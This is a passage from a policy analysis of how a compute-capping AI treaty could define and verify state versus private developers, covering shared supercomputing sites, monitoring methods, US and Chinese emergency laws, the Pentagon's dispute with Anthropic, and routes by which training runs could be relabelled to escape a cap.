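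One reply is that China would fear a very capable model whoever trained it, so it would have a reason for sabotage even if the work stayed in private companies. Aschenbrenner also thinks government protection is the only realistic defence against a determined state. However, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), US data centres rely on key components made in China, many of which could be compromised. Putting the government in charge would not replace those components.

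The reply is convincing about capability, but an openly declared national project would also show China who intended to use the model and against whom. A treaty exemption could make this worse. If the United States and China both exempted their national projects from a cap on training, the treaty would restrain their companies but permit the most provocative part of the race.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race among Western companies but might intensify the one with China. Its effect on security is also unclear, since the government could protect it better but foreign spies might try harder to get in. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organisation.

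Aschenbrenner answers that private companies would concentrate power too, with far weaker controls. He argues that courts, legislatures and military traditions have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. That is a good argument for public oversight, but the government could oversee several developers without merging them. An owner-based exemption would add to Hadshar and Davidson's concern, because no other developer in the country could legally train a model above the cap.

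### Who built and ran the Manhattan Project

Supporters of an AGI project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The government owned its main sites and the Army Corps of Engineers directed it under General Leslie Groves, but companies and universities did most of the work under contract.

| Site | Purpose | Main builder | Wartime operator |
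|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | DuPont | DuPont |
| Y-12 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium with magnets | Stone & Webster | Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak |
| K-25 at Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by gas diffusion | J.A. Jones Construction | Union Carbide, through a subsidiary |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | Army contractors | University of California |

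DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs and left Hanford in 1946. General Electric took over as operator, but the government still owned the plant and directed its work.

A test based on shareholdings would have classified DuPont as private throughout. Under the modern law of attribution, its plutonium production would have been an act of the United States, because the Army ordered it. This difference would have caused little practical difficulty, since DuPont did not make plutonium for anyone else.

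Congress then made the line even clearer with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government ownership of all fissile material, the material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Private companies could not own any until 1964. An AI company in a national project, by contrast, would already be training similar models for its own customers and would probably want to continue.

### Three possible designs

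A government could nationalise an existing developer. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the US government to expropriate the AI companies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any such control. A government could also create a new public corporation. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* draws on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress set up in 1933 to manage dams and electricity.

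Under a prime contractor design, one company signs the main government contract and hires other companies to help. The lead company stays privately owned and may keep its commercial business. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing is close to this design.

In a consortium, several companies own a joint venture and contribute staff, chips and models, while government officials direct its work. The officials might sit on its board or control it through a contract.

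The table shows how the CPTPP's percentage test and the law of attribution would classify each design.

| Design | Percentage test | Law of attribution | When the status changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised company | State-owned | State for the runs the government directs, or for all runs if the company becomes a state organ | On the share transfer under the percentage test, or on a government instruction or change in the law under attribution |
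| Prime contractor | Private | State for the runs the government orders | With each order, and back again for commercial runs |
| Consortium with government direction | State-owned if the government can appoint most of the board, otherwise private | State for the runs the government directs | On a change in board rights or with each directed run |

A nationalised company would therefore be the clearest case of a state developer under a treaty, but even then the two tests could give different dates for when it became one. The government might buy the company in March but not direct a training run until September. A project that worked only for the armed forces might not count as a state-owned enterprise under the percentage test, because it would not be mainly commercial.

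The prime contractor could switch between being a state and a private developer several times a year if it alternated between government and commercial training runs. The consortium might have no clear date on which it became part of the state. In Belfield's partnership, the companies' own projects would join in stages, so a rule would have to specify whether a developer becomes part of the state when it signs the agreement, sends its first staff or hands over its last training run.

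An exemption is also harder to apply when a developer's status changes during a training run. Suppose a treaty caps private training at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exempts state-owned developers. A private company spreads a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP evenly over 90 days, passing the cap on day 45, and the government buys 51% of the company after day 60. If inspectors look only at who owns the company when the run ends, the purchase excuses a violation that has already happened. If they look at ownership throughout the run, they can catch the violation, but they need dated records of both ownership and computation. A compulsory takeover could create the same problem.

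### Would one project make classification simpler?

A single national project would have some advantages for a treaty, because the drafters could name it, list its sites and reject every other developer's claim to be part of the state. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that an international monopoly on the most advanced AI would need less invasive monitoring than other restrictions on AI development, though it might erode national sovereignty.

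But their argument is about one organisation that controls the most advanced AI for the whole world. If the United States and China each had a national project and also let companies train frontier models, inspectors would still have to work out which training runs belonged to which developer.

This would be hard because the project would draw on AI companies. Its researchers would mostly come from them and might return with what they had learned. Its chips could come from the same companies, since building enough data centres from scratch would be slow and expensive. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of leading chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. The quickest way to start would be to take a company's finished base model and train it further.

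Models could also move from the government project to private companies. Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed, and points out that Boeing used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner. Boeing still had to design and build the airliner, whereas an AI company could copy the project's weights in hours. If the exemption covered only the project's training, the company would get a model it could not legally have trained itself.

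Drafters could deal with this by extending the restriction to every copy and descendant of a model trained above the cap. They could also bar the participating companies from exceeding the cap outside the project. Inspectors would then have to track training runs and weights across all those companies, even though the treaty named only one state developer.

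## Computing sites that serve government and commercial training

Since it is hard to settle whether a developer is state or private, inspectors might do better to start with the hardware. A company can change its shareholders in a day, but it still needs somewhere to put its chips. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although a handful can run the finished model.

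Chips are also easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that they are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of them, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

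Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. An inspector with a complete list of chips and buildings still would not know who was using them, because governments and companies often share sites.

### Who controls the shared sites

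The Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened to scientific users in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. AMD supplied part of the funding and most of the hardware, including more than 4,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI). The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility runs Lux for the Energy Department. The facility gives half of the machine's time to the Genesis Mission and sells the other half to public and private customers. AMD uses some of the paid half for its own development and testing. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, understands that AMD buys this time from the laboratory on a cost-recovery basis.

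The facility divides Lux by hours of use, so the government can use a chip one day and a paying company can use it the next. An inspector could not identify a fixed set of chips as the government's share.

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has much larger plans. In October 2025, the Department of Energy promised two machines there, Solstice with 100,000 accelerators and Equinox with 10,000, in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. The department expected Equinox in 2026, but that June Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as in the planning stages.

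In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities to help it build a supercomputing centre with 100,000 accelerators, which may be Solstice under another name. Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. Outside organisations could co-fund, sponsor or reserve computing capacity, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). Private investors might therefore own many of the chips in a government laboratory.

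The Energy Department also wants companies to build their own data centres on its land. In July 2025 it chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina.

Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run classified cloud regions, which are data centres cut off from the public internet and used for secret government work. Amazon opened one for top secret work in 2014.

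Since 2022, China's government has directed new data centres towards eight regional hubs under a project called Eastern Data, Western Computing. It wants to connect sites across the country so that a computing job can run wherever there is spare capacity.

| Arrangement | Who owns the site | Who owns the chips | Who sets the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux at Oak Ridge | US government | Unclear, since AMD and the government both invested | The laboratory, with half the hours for sale |
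| Planned machines at Argonne | US government | Unsettled, possibly private investors | Unsettled, but outsiders may be able to reserve time |
| Commercial data centres on federal land | US government, which leases out the land | The company | The company |
| Classified cloud regions | Usually the cloud company | Usually the cloud company | The agency chooses its jobs and the company runs the machines |
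| China's computing network | Telecom companies, cloud companies and local governments | Mostly the same bodies | Mostly each operator, though the state wants common scheduling |

The effect of an owner-based exemption would depend heavily on which column it used. If it covered every site on government land, a bank could train an exempt model in the paid half of Lux. If it covered only government-owned chips, it would miss most classified cloud regions, where agencies do some of their most secret work. A test based on the schedule comes closest to identifying who decided on a training run, but on Lux the result could change with every job.

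### What monitoring can establish

The article on chip use in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues calls for continuous monitoring at declared sites. Inspectors could combine several methods, each providing different information.

The simplest step is to count the chips and record their type. The size of the machine and the length of a training run then set an upper limit on the run's compute, as with Venado at Los Alamos.

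Power measurements help show how heavily the chips are being used. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. If an operator declares that half of its chips are idle but the site draws nearly full power, the declaration is wrong. Power use alone is weak evidence of what the chips are computing.

Traffic between chips is a better sign of whether a site is training models or answering users' questions. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange calculated adjustments to the model's weights. Answering a user's question usually takes only a small group of chips. Inspectors can measure this traffic, and Scher and colleagues would also let them limit its speed, so that a site could serve users but could not easily do a large training run.

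Numerical precision can distinguish AI from other scientific computing. Physical simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training can use 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Lux can perform about 60 times as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit.

Inspectors can check the size of a training run by having the operator declare what it ran, then repeating parts of the work on their own machines. If the results match, they can calculate the run's FLOP from the declared computation.

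An inspector can't tell from these measurements who a training job is for. If a navy and a bank pre-train the same model on the same data, the inspector will see the same power use and traffic, and get the same result by repeating the work. The data might help identify the customer, but the text for a general-purpose model comes largely from the same public sources whoever the customer is.

An inspector would have to get the customer's name from the operator's records instead. Some proposals would require computing providers to identify their customers, as banks must. Koopmanschap and Barten list this separately from checks on chip activity. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors but only two require providers to identify customers.

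This is a reasonable choice for most of the proposals, because a cap that applies to everyone does not depend on who the customer is. Under an owner-based exemption, however, whether a training run was legal could depend on the customer's identity. Even a truthful record might name only a contractor, so the inspector would still have to find out whether the contractor was working for a ministry.

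### How much an exempt partition could train

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators and reserves 20% of them for the government. Each accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as an H100, and a training run achieves 40% of that speed. If the treaty exempts the government's part, or partition, the calculation for 90 days is:

- Reserved accelerators: 20% of 100,000 = 20,000.
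- Speed in practice: 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.
- Length of the run: 90 days = about 7.8 million seconds.
- Total: 8 × 10¹⁸ × 7.8 million = about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about nine times the compute of the main Apertus run and more than Meta used for Llama 3.1.

Koopmanschap and Barten found specific ceilings on training compute in four of the eight proposals. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the ceiling at 10²⁷ but would require licences from 10²⁵.

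| Ceiling (FLOP) | What the exempt partition could do in 90 days | Time it needs to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 62 times the ceiling | 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 6 times the ceiling | 14 days |
| 10²⁷ | 6% of the ceiling | About 4 years |

The exemption would therefore make either of the lower ceilings ineffective. The partition could exceed the lowest one over a weekend, while companies using the other 80,000 accelerators in the same building would have to stay below it.

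Training on this partition alone would stay under the highest ceiling, at least for a run of ordinary length. But *A Narrow Path* also limits computing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and the 20,000 reserved accelerators run at twice that speed at full power.

Inspecting only the commercial part would also leave a model's total training compute unknown. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP and a company stops training a model in the commercial part at 9 × 10²³ FLOP. If the government then continues training it in its own partition, the total could exceed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP within 90 days, but inspectors would have recorded only 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

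The same problem could arise under the highest ceiling if the two parts worked on one model for long enough. In 360 days, the commercial part could perform just under 10²⁷ FLOP, and inspectors who saw only that part would find no violation. The exempt part could perform another 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would bring the total to about 24% above the ceiling.

Smaller machines raise the same difficulty under a low ceiling. Customers of Lux must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, where a node is a server with eight accelerators. Using the facility's figure for 8-bit training and 40% utilisation, even this minimum purchase allows about 10²⁵ FLOP. The Genesis Mission's half of Lux for a year is ten times as much. (Training with 16-bit numbers would roughly halve both figures.)

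An exempt partition would also undermine the search for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can reliably find a site with the power of about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to hide it, but that smaller sites are much harder to spot. Governments could spend a great deal looking for hidden clusters of that size while the treaty exempted one twice as large at a known site.

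### Checking the exempt part without reading its data

A defence ministry could reply that inspectors only need to know whether a training run broke the rules, and that they can learn this without seeing the model or its data. If so, a treaty could protect military secrets without exempting the government's partition.

Harack and colleagues describe how such a privacy-preserving check might work. While a job runs, the site produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from the job's code, data and weights. The commitments do not reveal this material, but anyone who later has access to it can use them to confirm that it has not been changed. The operator then sends the material in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and inspected. The centre checks the material against the commitments and tests, for example, whether the training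 stayed below the cap. The other government receives only the test results.

There are two main ways to produce the commitments. One uses "confidential computing", a set of security features that some leading AI chips already have. The other puts new devices in the site's network to record commitments about all the traffic. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and deploy devices outside the chips after several months of focused work, but say many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of using them at scale. Adding new mechanisms to the chips would take years.

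Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. The team still wants research on whether confidential computing can withstand the most sophisticated cyberattacks, and on how to build a neutral data centre that both sides could trust.

Their estimate deserves some weight because they assume that armed forces will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. But the estimate depends on governments making the effort, and few have much reason to start before they want an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident that monitoring could prevent violations at known sites, partly because inspectors could shut a site down if doubts remained. But they leave out legal and sovereignty problems, which are likely to be the main obstacles at a military site.

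Inspectors would still need some access to the exempt partition, even with privacy-preserving checks. Both systems that Harack and colleagues describe require the two sides to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Barnett warns that governments may refuse even to let others track the chips in sensitive military data centres. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it. This separation is harder at a shared site if the government part contains equipment other than ordinary AI servers.

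Scher and colleagues would let monitoring methods vary with how sensitive a site is for national security. If no available method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Turning off the chips at a site like Lux could also stop research on nuclear fusion and water forecasting.

A ministry that wants the exemption only for secrecy might accept these checks once they work. But if it wants to train above the cap, better privacy will not persuade it, because an accurate check would reveal the violation.

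Until the checks are ready, a treaty could leave a partition unmonitored only if it was too small to break the cap. About 130 accelerators running at full speed for 90 days could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,300 could reach 10²⁵, and about 130,000 could reach 10²⁷. A longer run would need fewer accelerators. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about two years at full speed to reach their ceiling.

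## Emergency powers that can turn a private developer into a state one

Many governments have emergency laws that let officials direct private companies. In 2026, the US government threatened to use such a law against Anthropic. A developer that is private when governments sign a treaty could therefore be working for the state later, with the same owners, staff and chips. Even perfect monitoring of the data centre it uses would not show that it had come under government orders.

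### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the law in question, the Defense Production Act, in 1950 during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its main powers:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets the president finance production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies.
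- Title VII includes voluntary agreements, in which companies cooperate on defence needs with some protection from competition law.

A priority order under Title I could make a cloud company serve a defence project first, which might interrupt a private developer's training run without giving the developer any orders. Financing usually leaves a company's owners in place, but a large enough purchase of shares could change the company's status under an ownership test. A bill now in Congress would limit the use of the Act for equity investments. A voluntary agreement could help AI companies pool chips and researchers for a national project, but they would join by choice.

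The government has used the Act for many purposes. In October 2026, President Trump said his administration would invoke it to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. President Biden had used Title VII in an executive order, since rescinded, that made AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests.

The Act was in force in late November 2026, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. Congress has to renew it periodically and has recently done so for only months at a time. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that it lapsed between October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 2026, then to September, and then to 11 December. The last extension is a clause in a stopgap funding law printed in the Congressional Record (2026). A few provisions, including the section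 on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains.

The bill in Congress would extend the Act to September 2031. The president can now use Title I whenever he thinks national defence requires it, but the bill would restrict its use to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. This restriction may be weaker than it looks, since the president himself declares national emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by August.

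### Whether the Act could force a company to train a model

Priority orders let the government go ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, such as access to a model. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) focuses on two broader powers in Title I of the act. The president can make a company accept a contract it is capable of performing, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration metals between military and civilian production, but presidents have rarely used it since.

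Lawyers disagree on whether the government can demand a product that a company does not normally make. Some federal agencies think it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, argues that Congress would have granted that power clearly if it had meant to. The regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

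Suppose the government wants a company's existing model without the contract terms that restrict its use. It could argue that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale differ. The company could argue that the restrictions are part of its service and that it offers no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein considers this a close question but thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

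The government would have a harder time forcing a company to retrain a model to remove its safeguards, because the retrained model looks much more like a new product. Its best argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Against this, Rozenshtein cites the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to support one of those attempts. The precedent is only a rough guide, because the FBI relied on a more general law that did not itself grant a power to compel production. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech if training decisions count as editorial choices, a question courts have not settled.

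An order to finish a training run already in progress would probably fall between these two cases. The company has the code, data and plan, so the government could call the work an existing service. But a company that trains models only for itself could reply that it sells access to finished models, not training. If the government also changed the training data or the safeguards, the order would look more like forced retraining.

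The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably obey under protest and ask a court to block the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. If the court refused, the company might finish the run before anyone decided whether the order was lawful.

### The limit on seizing companies

If the Act proves too weak, the president cannot take over an AI company without other legal authority. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened arms production. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

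In 1952, the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but officials considered the procedure too slow to use. Congress let that power expire in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but Congress wrote it with factories in mind.

The *Youngstown* ruling protects companies from seizure better than it would protect a treaty. The government held the mills for most of the nearly eight weeks before the ruling, and a similar delay would cover more than half of a 90-day training run. A state is internationally responsible for officials who exceed their powers, so even an unlawful order could make the run an act of the state. An ownership test might also miss this kind of state control, since the government took control of the mills without buying any shares.

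### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude model in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The company's contract prohibited autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

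Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of the company's AI. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use Claude without the company's agreement. Lawfare reported that the government had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by Friday, so the dispute has not settled what the Act allows.

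The government then took three measures against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

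Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August, the judge in the California case called the government's evidence "slim" and ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

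The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September. It had refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", and considered the financial risk to one company relatively contained.

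The D.C. Circuit then held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists among the evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

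The two rulings are compatible because the D.C. Circuit did not dispute the California judge's view that the first law requires a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the second law also requires a bad motive. The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Anthropic government-wide.

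Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

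The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* supports the government with a serious argument that accountable officials must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by choosing another supplier. The risk is a much weaker justification for the original ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

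Rozenshtein points out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other its technology as essential. A ministry might still coherently worry about relying on a supplier that could refuse it. But the designation pushed the company away from the Pentagon, while a production order could have put it under the Pentagon's direction. An inspector in the last week of February could not have known which would happen.

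### Stopping a release is not directing a training run

A government can also intervene after a company has trained a model, as the White House reportedly did when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Officials do not need a special statute to make such a request, but a company that wants government contracts and permits may find it hard to refuse. The exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems, by contrast, was a formal decision under procurement law.

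Neither intervention determined what a developer trained. If officials order a company to withhold a finished model, that decision may be attributable to the state, but the earlier training run is not. A government order to begin, continue or change a run would affect the weights.

The distinction is less clear when officials allow a release only after further training. For example, they might require a company to train its model to refuse to help with cyberattacks. If the same safety rule applies to every company, this looks like ordinary regulation, such as requiring car makers to fit seat belts. The training looks more like a state project if officials choose the data and supervise the work for a ministry.

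### China's intelligence and mobilisation laws

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the necessary help, and the Chinese verb it uses can mean either "request" or "require".

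Some American officials read these duties as giving the state access to any Chinese company's technology. Huawei read them more narrowly. In 2018 it gave US regulators a Chinese law firm's opinion that the state could not lawfully make the company plant spying software in its telecoms equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that legal limits mean little if a company has no realistic way to enforce them against the Communist Party.

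Clarke's point is persuasive when senior officials care about a demand. But Articles 7 and 14 do not mention training AI models, and help with intelligence work more naturally suggests handing over information or giving access to a system. An agency could still argue that finishing a model for intelligence analysts is necessary support, since the law sets no precise limit.

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is better suited to taking over production. It applies fully once the national legislature's standing committee decides on general or partial mobilisation in response to a threat to the country. Officials can then requisition civilian equipment and facilities, with compensation, and assign companies to military production. Those facilities could plausibly include a data centre.

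On paper, a Chinese mobilisation order needs a more formal trigger than an American order under Title I, which currently does not require a declared emergency. In practice, Chinese officials may not need either law, because they control licences and can pressure managers privately. The PLA's paid tenders suggest that it seldom uses compulsion, but refusals would be hard to detect. A Chinese company asked to help an intelligence agency would have to keep the request secret, whereas Anthropic's refusal became public and led to two lawsuits.

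### An order on day 60

Suppose a treaty caps private training at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exempts state developers. A privately owned company starts a 90-day run that uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. At the end of day 60, its government orders it to finish the model for the defence ministry, which will pay for the remaining work. The staff, chips and shareholders stay the same.

| Test | Days 1–60 | Days 61–90 |
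|---|---|---|
| Majority of shares, votes or board appointments (CPTPP) | Private | Private |
| State organ (Article 4) | Private | Private, unless a law makes the company an organ |
| Use of public powers (Article 5) | Private | Probably private |
| State instruction, direction or control (Article 8) | Private | State |
| Later adoption by the state (Article 11) | State only if the government adopts the earlier work | State if the government adopts the run |
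| Governmental authority (WTO) | Probably private | Open to dispute |
| Who pays | Company | Ministry |

The order makes no difference under the ownership test. It does matter under Article 8, but the company might argue that it would have finished the run anyway. A tribunal would probably still attribute the last 30 days of training to the state, because the company was acting on an instruction and was no longer free to stop. An order only to deliver the finished model to the ministry before anyone else would be a weaker basis for attributing the training.

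Under the WTO test, one emergency order is weak evidence about the company as a whole, but a series of them might show that the government had meaningful control over it.

Dividing the run by developer would also undermine the cap:

- Days 1–60: 60 × 2 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Days 61–90: 30 × 2 × 10²⁴ = 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Whole run: 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 20% above the cap.

Each part is below the cap, but the finished model is above it. Inspectors would have to add up all the computation that went into the model, as they would at a shared computing site.

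### Three rules for a change of status

If the treaty fixed the developer's status at the start of the run, the company would count as private for all 90 days. The order would not exempt it, so it would have to stop when it reached the cap at the end of day 75. This rule is fairly easy to apply because inspectors would know on the first day which limit to use.

A government could avoid the rule by saving the weights on day 60 and calling the rest of the training a new run by the state. To prevent this, the treaty would need to treat training that continues from existing weights as part of the same run. A government could also claim the exemption by ordering the company to start the run, then withdraw the order two days later. The company would then have 88 days of exempt training for its own purposes.

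Deciding the developer's status at the end of the run would be worse, because a late order could excuse the whole run, just as a late share purchase could under an ownership test. Inspectors who saw the run pass the cap after day 75 would not know whether it was a violation, because the government might still issue an order on day 89. A well-connected company could start an illegal run in the hope that the government would issue an order before it finished.

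A duty to report every change in a developer's status would give inspectors a dated record, but it would not by itself determine whether a training run was legal. The duty would have to fall on governments, because Article 7 of China's intelligence law could forbid a company to report a request, and American orders for secret programmes might be classified. The treaty would also have to define what counts as a change. A signed production order would count, but it is less clear whether Hegseth's threat to Anthropic or the White House's request to OpenAI should. Governments could rely on private pressure if only formal orders counted, but they might have to report routine conversations with suppliers if every request did.

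Governments would also be reluctant to report orders for secret military work, and they would have an obvious reason to hide those orders if the treaty capped state developers.

Combining the rules would work better. The government would have to claim the exemption before the run began and report any later change, which could remove the exemption but not create one. The company ordered to work for the ministry on day 60 would still be subject to the cap, and a company released from state orders on day 2 would lose its exemption. Defence ministries would probably object, because an emergency is when they would most want to take over a private training run and finish it.

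## How a model can be moved under an exemption by changing its developer

An emergency order can change a developer's status against its will. A company and a government can also agree to relabel a training run so that it falls under an exemption, whether the treaty exempts state developers or companies.

### Five routes

If a treaty exempts state developers, the simplest way for a private company to train a model above the cap is through a government contract. A ministry orders the model, pays a nominal price and registers as the developer. The company carries out the training run it had already planned and keeps a copy of the weights. If the treaty exempted companies instead, a ministry could specify only the performance it needed and leave the company as the developer of record.

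The developer could also set up a special-purpose company, which exists only for one project. A state fund would take 51% of the shares. The developer would take 49%, lend its staff and get an option to buy out the fund when the training run ends. The new company would then be state-owned for as long as the exemption requires. A government that wanted to use an exemption for private companies would instead take the 49% and influence the company through private agreements.

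In split training, a company trains a model up to the cap and a state laboratory continues training from its weights. If the exemption covered companies instead, a government agency would train first and a contractor would finish.

An exempt developer could instead do the whole training run and transfer the finished weights to a developer that could not lawfully have trained them. Nobody would have to disguise who did the training. The last route, open to both companies and government agencies, is to use a partner in another state, such as an exempt institute or a data centre in a country outside the treaty.

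| Route | Definition it exploits | Main cost to the parties | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | The developer is whoever orders or pays for the run | The ministry takes on legal responsibility, and the company accepts its conditions | The contract, payments and any earlier plans for the same run |
| Special-purpose company | A state developer is one with majority state ownership | Legal fees and the fund's share of any profit | Share register, buy-out option and staff loans |
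| Split training | A run is one developer's computation | Sharing weights and code | Saved weights and training logs from both developers |
| Transfer of weights | The rule covers training but not possession | Loss of exclusive use and a higher risk of theft | Licence and file-transfer logs |
| Foreign partner | The rule binds developers in one jurisdiction | The partner's fee and exposure to foreign law | Chip sales and the data centre's customer records |

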